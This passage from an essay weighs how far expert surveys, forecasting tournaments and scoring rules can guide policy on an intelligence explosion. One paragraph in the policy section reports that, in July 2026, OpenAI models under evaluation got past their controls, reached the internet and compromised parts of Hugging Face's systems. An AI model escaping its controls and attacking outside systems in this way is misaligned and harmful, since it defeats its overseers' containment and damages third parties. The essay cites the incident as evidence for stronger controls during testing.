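Her strongest evidence is about the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, rather than the explosion argument. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of superhuman machines gave that risk the same median probability as everyone else, 5 percent, so activists for AI safety didn't produce the result. The same check would be useful for the explosion argument. A vague invitation also can't prevent all selection, since a researcher who considers long-range speculation a waste of time might ignore any email about the future of AI.

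Some known biases make the published dates too late. Researchers who were undergraduates in Asia were only 84 percent as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who did reply expected machines to match people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

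The choice of whom to invite can matter even more than who replies, as Müller and Bostrom's four groups show.

| Group | Replied | Year for a 50% chance | AI far beyond people within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on general AI | 65% | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
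| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 | 5% | 55% |

The first group had chosen to attend meetings about building general AI, knew the organisers of the poll, and supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Without them, the overall figure of 75 percent within thirty years would have been much lower. The contrast with a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College is even sharper. Of 123 people who voted there on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent said in more than fifty years and another 41 percent said never. In 2009, a small poll at a conference on general AI gave a median date of 2045 for machines capable of Nobel-level research.

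### Laboratories and universities

A survey median doesn't explain why people disagree. To find out, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were at universities, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

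Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. These numbers are weak evidence of what the profession as a whole believes, because of how Field and colleagues selected the 182 people they invited. They found some by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and others through workshops on self-improving AI or personal contacts. They did ask for people who might disagree, but they were unlikely to choose someone who had never thought about the subject.

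Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research by steadily improving existing methods. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would first require a conceptual breakthrough. Former company researchers had mixed views. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be too gradual for any single turning point. The counts are approximate because the study used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts by position.

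Each side had explanations for the other's views. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, and one former employee recalled hearing confident objections that proved wrong within two years. A doctoral student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. Sceptics replied that companies exaggerate because they depend on investors, and some company researchers agreed that believers are more likely to take jobs there.

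These pressures would exist whether or not an explosion is coming, so they don't show which side is right. Company researchers did have one advantage, because they could see how well unreleased models worked. METR later found that AI had sped up Anthropic's research, which supports those who said in 2025 that the loop was becoming important. But that claim was less controversial than the claim that growth would be explosive. Sixteen of the 25 interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power, and a doubling of the pace of research doesn't resolve them.

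### Does building AI teach people where it leads?

People who train AI systems know things that bear directly on an explosion, such as how many of their experiments fail and how often they wait for chips. But they have no special knowledge of how quickly factories, laboratories and regulators would respond to a flood of new ideas. The AI Impacts question covers both, since it asks about technological progress in general. Experts in a subject have also often not been good at forecasting it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

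In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much slower progress in their field would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less effort by researchers or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. This is weak evidence against an explosion driven by software alone, in which the number of researchers would multiply while the number of chips stayed the same. It is weak because so many people answered 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question, and because halving the number of researchers is very different from multiplying it by a thousand.

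Respondents share most of their sources as well. They read the same papers and saw the same systems launched, and several of the 25 interviewees cited the same chart from METR. Averaging removes errors that people make independently, but not errors they have in common. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation ρ, then n respondents are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 299 people who judged the explosion argument in 2023 are worth 4.9 independent judges. If all 2,778 had answered, they would have been worth 5.0.

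Experts may also hold their stated probabilities only loosely. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* observes that some researchers, when asked, say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, yet seem to live as before. Ramsey and de Finetti measured belief by willingness to bet, and by that standard the researchers' behaviour casts some doubt on their stated belief. They may still hold it, because there may be little that one person can usefully do about it.

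Grace's general defence is that governments have to guess anyway, and she would rather they drew on thousands of fairly well-informed people than on the unspoken assumptions of whoever decides. She calls the numbers rough estimates that should prompt more careful study, without claiming that they are reliable forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore the numbers altogether.

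### What a median is worth as evidence

A forecaster can treat the median expert answer as evidence without adopting it, by asking how surprising that answer would be if her own view were right.

Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 5 percent chance of following human-level AI, mainly because she is 70 percent sure that Good's argument contains a mistake any AI researcher would notice. She puts the chance of an explosion at 1 percent if the argument contains such a mistake and 15 percent if it doesn't. She then learns that the median researcher thinks the argument is 41–60 percent likely to be right. She would expect a median that high 10 percent of the time if there were an obvious mistake and 50 percent of the time if there weren't. By Bayes' rule, her credence in the mistake falls from 70 to 32 percent, and her credence in an explosion doubles to about 10 percent. Her estimate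 is still far below the median because she still has her other doubts.

Someone who has already worked through the growth models should change her estimate much less in response to the surveys. She knew that the argument had no obvious mistake, and the respondents' opinions come largely from evidence she has already counted. The fall in the expected date from 2060 to 2047 should also affect her estimate much less, since she too saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 appear between those two surveys.

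A forecaster can often learn more from experts' reasons than from their estimates, because she can check the reasons against later events. In 15 of the 25 interviews, the researcher distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas for them, and many expected the second to be harder for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Favaro and Clark's comparison of decisions that people and AI made about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the human researchers 50 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This evidence is limited, because Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes these models, and because choosing well at one step of a project is easier than recognising an idea worth years of work. But a forecaster who doubted an intelligence explosion because machines lack research judgement now has less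 reason to, whatever the next survey's median is.

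## Have forecasters of such events earned trust?

When a forecaster can't fully explain her probabilities, people often trust her because her earlier forecasts were accurate. Nobody has a record of forecasting singularities, so she can only offer her record on other questions. The value of that record depends on how people score it and on whether skill at those questions carries over to forecasting a singularity.

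### Two ways to score a forecast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

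The *Brier score* squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* takes the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and drops the minus sign. Lower is better for both scores.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
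|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 13.8 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules both reward honesty. Someone who believes that an event has a 20 percent chance expects a Brier penalty of 0.16 if she says so, and 0.17 if she says 10 or 30 percent instead. Because the Brier penalty can't exceed 1, a forecast of one in a million is penalized hardly more than a forecast of 2.3 percent when the event happens. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives zero to something that happens receives an infinite penalty that later forecasts can't offset.

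A single result is poor evidence of a forecaster's skill. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives many events a 2.3 percent chance, about one in 43 of them will happen, so a useful track record must cover many questions.

### Old dates for human-level AI

Most early predictions about AI can't be scored because they give a date without a probability. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 of them for *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) and found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They also reported that experts' dates looked much like non-experts' dates. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this second result to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had reached the prediction, not whether they were an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made this mistake.

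The clustering is still a reason for suspicion, since a date 20 years away is close enough to excite people but won't be tested soon. But we can't infer from it how confident the forecasters were. Someone who names a year might give it a 30 percent chance or a 90 percent chance, and only the second forecast would be badly wrong if the year passed without the event. Some of the old forecasts also haven't expired, including Vinge's, whose window closes in 2030.

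### The tournament of 2022

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and asked them 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about 2100. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters to contribute skill at prediction. The two groups would discuss the questions in teams, with money at stake, and converge on good answers.

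AI experts and superforecasters didn't converge on the risk of extinction from AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. (Extinction and a singularity could each happen without the other.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, although the institute paid them for persuading others.

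Rational people can still disagree after hearing the same argument. If both groups hear an argument that they consider twice as likely to exist if the danger is real than if it isn't, Bayes' rule moves one from 3 to 5.8 percent and the other from 0.38 to 0.76 percent, so they remain almost as far apart in relative terms. But these groups barely moved in either direction after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when nobody was likely to prove them wrong, noting that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

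The format may have contributed too. In a comment on the announcement, one participant recalled that replies to his reasoning often took over a week, and by then he had forgotten it. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Forty-two percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. So the 3 percent figure doesn't fairly represent what AI experts believed in 2022.

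### How the short questions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. These included the Olympiad question and questions on three language-model benchmarks, which test competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). AI did much better on all four than either group expected. Superforecasters had given these results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

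The four results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. It is therefore fairer to describe each group as making one large mistake about the speed of AI, with the superforecasters making the larger one. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to 1 in 500.

The same experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, so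 their record gives no reason to trust one group over the other about 2100.

More surprisingly, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such algorithms. But a singularity would break every trend, and a program that predicts "no singularity next year" every year will have a perfect record until one happens.

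The tournament's organisers hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust, but accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views about the risks up to 2100. Short-range skill may not carry over to long-range forecasts, or 38 questions, many of them easy for a trivial algorithm, may be too few to reveal who has skill. We can't tell from the answers which explanation is right, but under either one, a good score so far is little reason to prefer someone's estimate for 2100.

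### Too slow, too fast and about right

Other forecasters also underestimated scores on AI benchmarks. In an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated the scores the most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that machine learning researchers improved in the second year, while the superforecasters again guessed too low. The best-calibrated forecasts were Steinhardt's own and those of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

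The pattern continued into 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent almost immediately. But a reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved 3 of them.

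In spring 2026, the same panel's experts predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

A different group of 421 people, most with some experience in AI, did much better. At the start of 2025, they forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year. The table gives their median forecasts, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

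| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

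Half of this unusually bullish group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet the group still underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later, so, as in the tournament, short-term accuracy didn't distinguish people with different long-term views.

The forecasts in *AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction, overestimating the pace of progress. In this scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding and then research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), concludes that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75 percent, but almost half of those predictions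 concern computing power. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 104 percent of the pace in the scenario's model but 66 percent of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

They calculate that if the rest of the scenario also unfolds at 65 percent of the predicted speed, the leap to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or somewhat later if growth in computing power and staff slows. But a scenario can be right about benchmarks and company revenue in its first year and still be completely wrong about a leap in its third, because the first year's results don't test whether the leap happens.

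One of the measures that lagged behind their scenario has since moved closer to it. The scenario had AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, which looked far off in February. METR's later work at Anthropic implies a 1.3- to 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. The measures aren't identical, but anyone who dismissed the scenario in February because of this gap now has a reason to reconsider.

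### Dates that move both ways

*AI 2027* pushed its own dates later during 2025, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves them slightly earlier. Metaculus's median date for general AI has also changed direction. It was 2031 in December 2024, according to Todd, and 2033 in February 2026, according to *Situational Awareness*, a forum post that grades another set of AI predictions after two years. By 26 July, Metaculus's own list of questions gave October 2032. To count as general AI, a system has to pass a long Turing test and direct a robot to assemble a model car, among other things.

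Forecasters should revise their dates in response to news, but a forecaster who can tell in advance which way her next revision will go should already have made it. According to *Situational Awareness*, typical expert dates moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in the six years to 2026. A shift this large suggests that people were slow to take in the evidence. The small reversals since 2024 look healthier, although they also show that a Metaculus date can easily move by a year or two in either direction within months.

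Definitions can matter more than any of these shifts. On a separate question, Metaculus forecasters gave "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 a 96 percent chance. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agree with that figure because the question only requires AI to do well on graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think the forecast is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace workers, let alone anything more dramatic.

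### The forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a mathematical argument against relying on track records. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they judge, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the truth. G does too, except that she reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. They calculate that F would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, so in practice nobody could detect G's error from her track record.

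G's floor matters for only one event in a hundred, and even there it worsens her score very little on average. Luck changes both scores a lot, so detecting the floor's effect takes many forecasts. If the floor is ε, here 0.01, the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

But F and G judge different events in this thought experiment, so their luck differs. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, so F and G get identical scores on the 99 percent of events above the floor, and the luck on those events cancels out. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, so the arithmetic below is not theirs.

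For an event whose true probability p is below the floor, G's expected logarithmic penalty exceeds F's by about

ε − p + p × ln(p/ε)

Averaged over all events, including those where the two agree, this comes to ε²/4. The variance of the difference, which measures the remaining luck, is also about ε²/4. After N shared events, F therefore leads by Nε²/4 on average, and luck typically shifts the result by √N × ε/2. The lead equals the typical effect of luck when

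N = 4/ε²

With a floor of 1 percent, F's expected lead equals the typical effect of luck after 40,000 events. For a 95 percent chance that F is ahead, the expected lead must be 1.645 times the typical effect of luck, which takes about 108,000 events. For the Brier score, the numbers are 30,000 and 81,000. These are still very large tournaments, but the numbers needed for a 95 percent chance are roughly a thousand times smaller for the logarithmic score and about 12 million times smaller for the Brier score.

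An organiser who specifically wants to catch G can do better still by asking only about unlikely events. If G gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 events whose real chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If her forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 percent.

The habit that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about is real. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to put the chance of a huge Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years below 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Wording can have a similar effect. College graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when the question asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it showed example odds and asked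 for odds. Nobody has repeated this test on experts or superforecasters.

All of this is a serious problem for a claim that the chance of extinction is 1 percent rather than one in a million. It is a much smaller problem for probabilities between 5 and 50 percent, where most estimates for an intelligence explosion fall. Suppose forecasters F and G assess the same independent events, and F correctly gives each a 5 percent chance while G gives each 20 percent. About 40 events are enough to give F a 95 percent chance of scoring better than G under either rule.

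Narayanan and Kapoor add that the infinite penalty for a forecast of zero encourages people to report the top of their range, but they concede in a footnote that the scoring rules reward reporting the mean. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 percent does best by saying about 5 percent. The mean of a lopsided range can be well above its median, but it is the right number for deciding whether a precaution is worth taking, so the incentive does no harm when forecasts are used that way.

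Their better argument, which needs no mathematics, is that being good at forecasting one kind of event doesn't make someone good at forecasting a very different kind. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her. The 40 events that expose G have the same limitation, because they could be elections, product launches or benchmark scores, but not singularities.

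### Scoring people against each other

Also, nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until that year. *Reciprocal scoring* avoids the wait by rewarding each forecaster for predicting what other forecasters will say. If everyone works hard on the question and expects the others to do the same, each forecaster's best guess about the others' answers is their own best estimate of the truth. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The 2022 tournament used a version of it for its long-range questions.

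As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, this depends on two assumptions: that more effort brings people closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Both are doubtful for events like these, because there may be little evidence for extra effort to uncover, and people can base their guesses on the medians the institute has published.

Suppose a superforecaster privately comes to believe there is a 5 percent chance of extinction from AI. She knows that her group's last median was 0.38 percent and has no reason to think the others' views have changed. To win the prize, she should write something close to 0.38. If all of them privately changed their minds in the same way, the published median could still be 0.38 percent.

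This also makes it hard to interpret the tournament's finding that participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have been wiser in general. But people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone whose view is close to the median has an advantage at guessing it, even if the median is wrong. Reciprocal scoring can encourage careful thought about a distant event, but the scores don't show whether a consensus is well informed or mistaken.

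### What a missed milestone says about a singularity

Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI benchmark scores, so it is reasonable to raise their other AI estimates for near dates, but there is less reason to do so for distant ones. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 1 percent chance in each coming year, and milestones show that AI is three years ahead of where she thought. If we treat this as three extra years of chances, her probability for the next four years rises from 3.9 to 6.8 percent. Her probability for the 74 years to 2100 rises only from 52.5 to 53.9 percent, because three extra years add little to so long a period.

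She might also decide from the milestones that her yearly 1 percent is too low, which would change the century figure much more. That decision depends on what she thinks the benchmarks measure. Some people expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that good scores translate into the ability to do whole jobs. A surprisingly high score would give them no reason to change their date.

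Even a large change in the date wouldn't settle whether an intelligence explosion would follow. That depends on the returns to research, and high scores in mathematics and programming are weak evidence of those returns. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-term indicators, so they disagreed mostly about what comes afterwards.

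More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he has, the superforecasters will receive another heavy logarithmic penalty, 4.6 compared with 2.4 for the experts, though they could still be right to doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

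## Should a prospect nobody can quantify shape political priorities now?

Forecasters have no track record of predicting singularities, so an official who hears that the chance of an intelligence explosion this century is 5 percent can fairly ask why she should act on that number. Critics give several reasons not to, some much stronger than others.

Most of the political argument is about human extinction, which people often confuse with the singularity. A singularity could leave everyone alive and much richer, and AI could help someone make a deadly virus without any intelligence explosion. If an explosion has a 10 percent chance, and one explosion in five would kill everyone, the chance of extinction by that route is 2 percent. An official who used the 2 percent figure for the explosion itself would prepare far too little for one. An objection to estimates of extinction also may not apply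 to estimates of a singularity.

### Huang, Hinton and the bus

On Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quotes Huang as saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."

Hinton doesn't claim that it is. A month earlier he had told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess", and NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that he also called the figure a gut feeling. According to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), he told The Guardian that he gives a number anyway to convey that the risk is serious, although nobody knows how serious. He said that if you heard a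 bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on.

The exact probability of a crash hardly matters when deciding whether to take the bus. If the ride is worth $20 more to you than walking, and you count a serious crash as a loss of $1 million, walking is the better choice if the chance of a crash is above 1 in 50,000. A guess of 10 percent could be nearly 5,000 times too high, and walking would still be the right choice.

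This works because walking is such a small sacrifice. Stopping AI development could be a large one, delaying new medicines by years, for example, and a government might reasonably do it only if the chance of disaster were above, say, 5 percent. A gut feeling of 10 percent that could easily be ten times too high isn't reliable enough to settle that decision. So Hinton's defence is good enough for precautions that require little sacrifice, but not for those that require a great deal.

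Huang has given a number too. NDTV Profit reports his claim that there is a 0 percent chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, as summarised in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). That objection applies to a confident zero at least as much as to 10 percent. The two men may also disagree less than they appear to, since the same person could give extinction a 0.1 percent chance by 2030 and a 15 percent chance by 2060.

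It is hard to tell how far apart they are because reports disagree about what Hinton's 10 to 20 percent measures. Infobae and Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton* give it as the chance of human extinction in the coming decades, Scribner as the chance of societal collapse, and NDTV Profit as the chance of catastrophic harm. Hinton also told the BBC that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). If that figure and the one for the coming decades are both right, at least half of the danger falls in the first ten years, which he may not have meant. These numbers can serve as a warning, but they are too loose for a cost-benefit calculation.

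The bus comparison also doesn't fit the singularity, because a crash is bad for everyone on board, whereas a singularity might bring enormous benefits, a disaster or both. A 10 percent chance of a singularity is a reason to prepare, but an official can't judge from that figure whether to hope for it or try to prevent it.

### Laws that rest on a guess

Huang objects on scientific grounds, but Narayanan and Kapoor have a better objection, which is about legitimacy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids companies to release AI models for anyone to download owes people an explanation, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't, because people can ignore the odds. Under such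 a ban, a small hospital that might have run one of these models for free would have to pay for a closed one because of a danger that its managers may consider fanciful.

Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that none of the three ways to justify a probability works for extinction from AI. Induction needs similar past cases, and they find none that are similar enough. Deduction needs a reliable theory. Astronomers have one for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory for the development and control of AI.

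That leaves judgement as the basis for an estimate. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters explained their estimates mostly with speculation, for example that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Their estimates varied enormously, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good record on other questions can show whose estimates to believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker for the singularity than for extinction. The world economy has sped up twice before, which is some evidence, though weak. The growth equation for AI research provides a rough theory, although its answer depends heavily on guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones as a guide to policy. They write that if they believed AI would match human intelligence by 2040, they would want the world to make a safe transition a priority. An intelligence explosion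 is more like a milestone than like extinction, because people would still be alive and could measure it.

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments use judgement about unprecedented events all the time. In mid-December 2021, for example, forecasters on Metaculus gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34 percent chance. They had raised it to 45 percent by 28 January 2022 and to 70 percent on 11 February, while some newspapers were still saying no invasion would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February, so an official who followed the forecasts would have had about two weeks to prepare. But this case is weak support for a forecast about 2100, because the forecasters could see troops gathering at the border and countries have invaded their neighbours many times.

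Nuclear war is a closer comparison. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and nobody has a reliable probability for the next. The US State Department still staffs a centre day and night to keep a misunderstanding from turning into a nuclear exchange, and the reason for doing so doesn't depend on an agreed probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since the centre takes away nobody's freedom. If so, their principle limits only what a state may forbid, and a government can make the singularity a priority by studying it, watching for it and preparing for it, without stopping anyone from releasing a model.

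Doing nothing also needs a justification, even when the alternative is a ban. If a man wants to store dynamite in a terraced house, his neighbours can object without calculating the chance of an explosion. A government that lets companies build a possibly dangerous machine likewise imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and could reasonably object. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on advocates of restrictions, because those advocates appeal to high estimates of the risk. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader's comment under their essay rightly objects that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk can't also know that a policy would raise it.

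The neighbours do know that dynamite explodes, however, so on this point the comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Citizens can reasonably ask for some evidence of danger before they accept a ban, but that evidence need not be a probability. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got past their controls, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident is a reason to require stronger controls during such tests, and anyone can examine it, including people who think a singularity is impossible. The objection from legitimacy therefore applies to laws supported only by someone's probability estimate, and is much weaker against laws supported by evidence of this kind.

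Another reader of the essay noticed a separate problem with using a single probability to judge a policy. An official needs to know the probability both with the policy and without it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and everybody was sure that engineers would deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. The reader thinks there is no natural "without" case for AI, since companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product people will buy, and concludes that probabilities are useless here.

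A forecaster can still compare the probability of a singularity under two specified laws, but many published figures rest on different assumptions about policy. Chalmers's estimates exclude deliberate prevention, so they describe a world without a policy against a singularity. A researcher who answers a survey may already have allowed for regulation, so she could say 10 percent where Chalmers would say 20, even if they agreed completely about the technology.

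### No idea, so no worry

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee the results of a change this large, and that this is a reason to go ahead. He points out that people at the start of the printing press had no real idea what it would bring. It helped produce the scientific revolution and also the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he would still choose to have it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He adds that people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because disaster is easier to describe than a complicated future in which things hold together.

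Scott Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is concluding that things will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution), he imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody knows what it will do. Nobody would be reassured if someone listed a hundred possibilities, such as that the aliens are missionaries, want to buy uranium, or died long ago, and then gave "they kill us all" a 1 percent chance because it is one item out of a hundred.

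A possibility isn't negligible just because it is one of many. Any detailed story about the next century is unlikely, but an intelligence explosion includes many such stories. If there are 100 distinct ways it could happen and each has a 0.1 percent chance, the chance that one of them happens is 10 percent.

If Alexander's reply meant that ignorance is a reason for alarm, though, it would also have justified alarm about printing, railways and the telephone, because people knew very little about their long-run effects when they were new. His rule that total uncertainty means 50 percent gives absurd results for such inventions. If ten of them had each had an independent 50 percent chance of destroying civilisation, the probability of civilisation surviving all ten would have been 1 in 1,024.

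The starship is frightening because we know that somebody built a machine far beyond our abilities and sent it here. If astronomers had reported only an unexplained dot of light, we would know just as little about its purpose, but hardly anyone would worry. Likewise, the case for taking a singularity seriously has to come from particular facts, such as that companies are trying to automate AI research and have already sped it up. Alexander accepts that anyone with an estimate other than 50 percent has to make a specific case for it, and this applies to his own 33 percent for extinction as much as to Cowen's "distant possibility".

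Cowen has a better argument. He imagines being asked whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that the calm decades most living Americans remember were going to end anyway, through war or other upheaval, and that AI might help people deal with other dangers. According to a summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), he also considers people worried about AI too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

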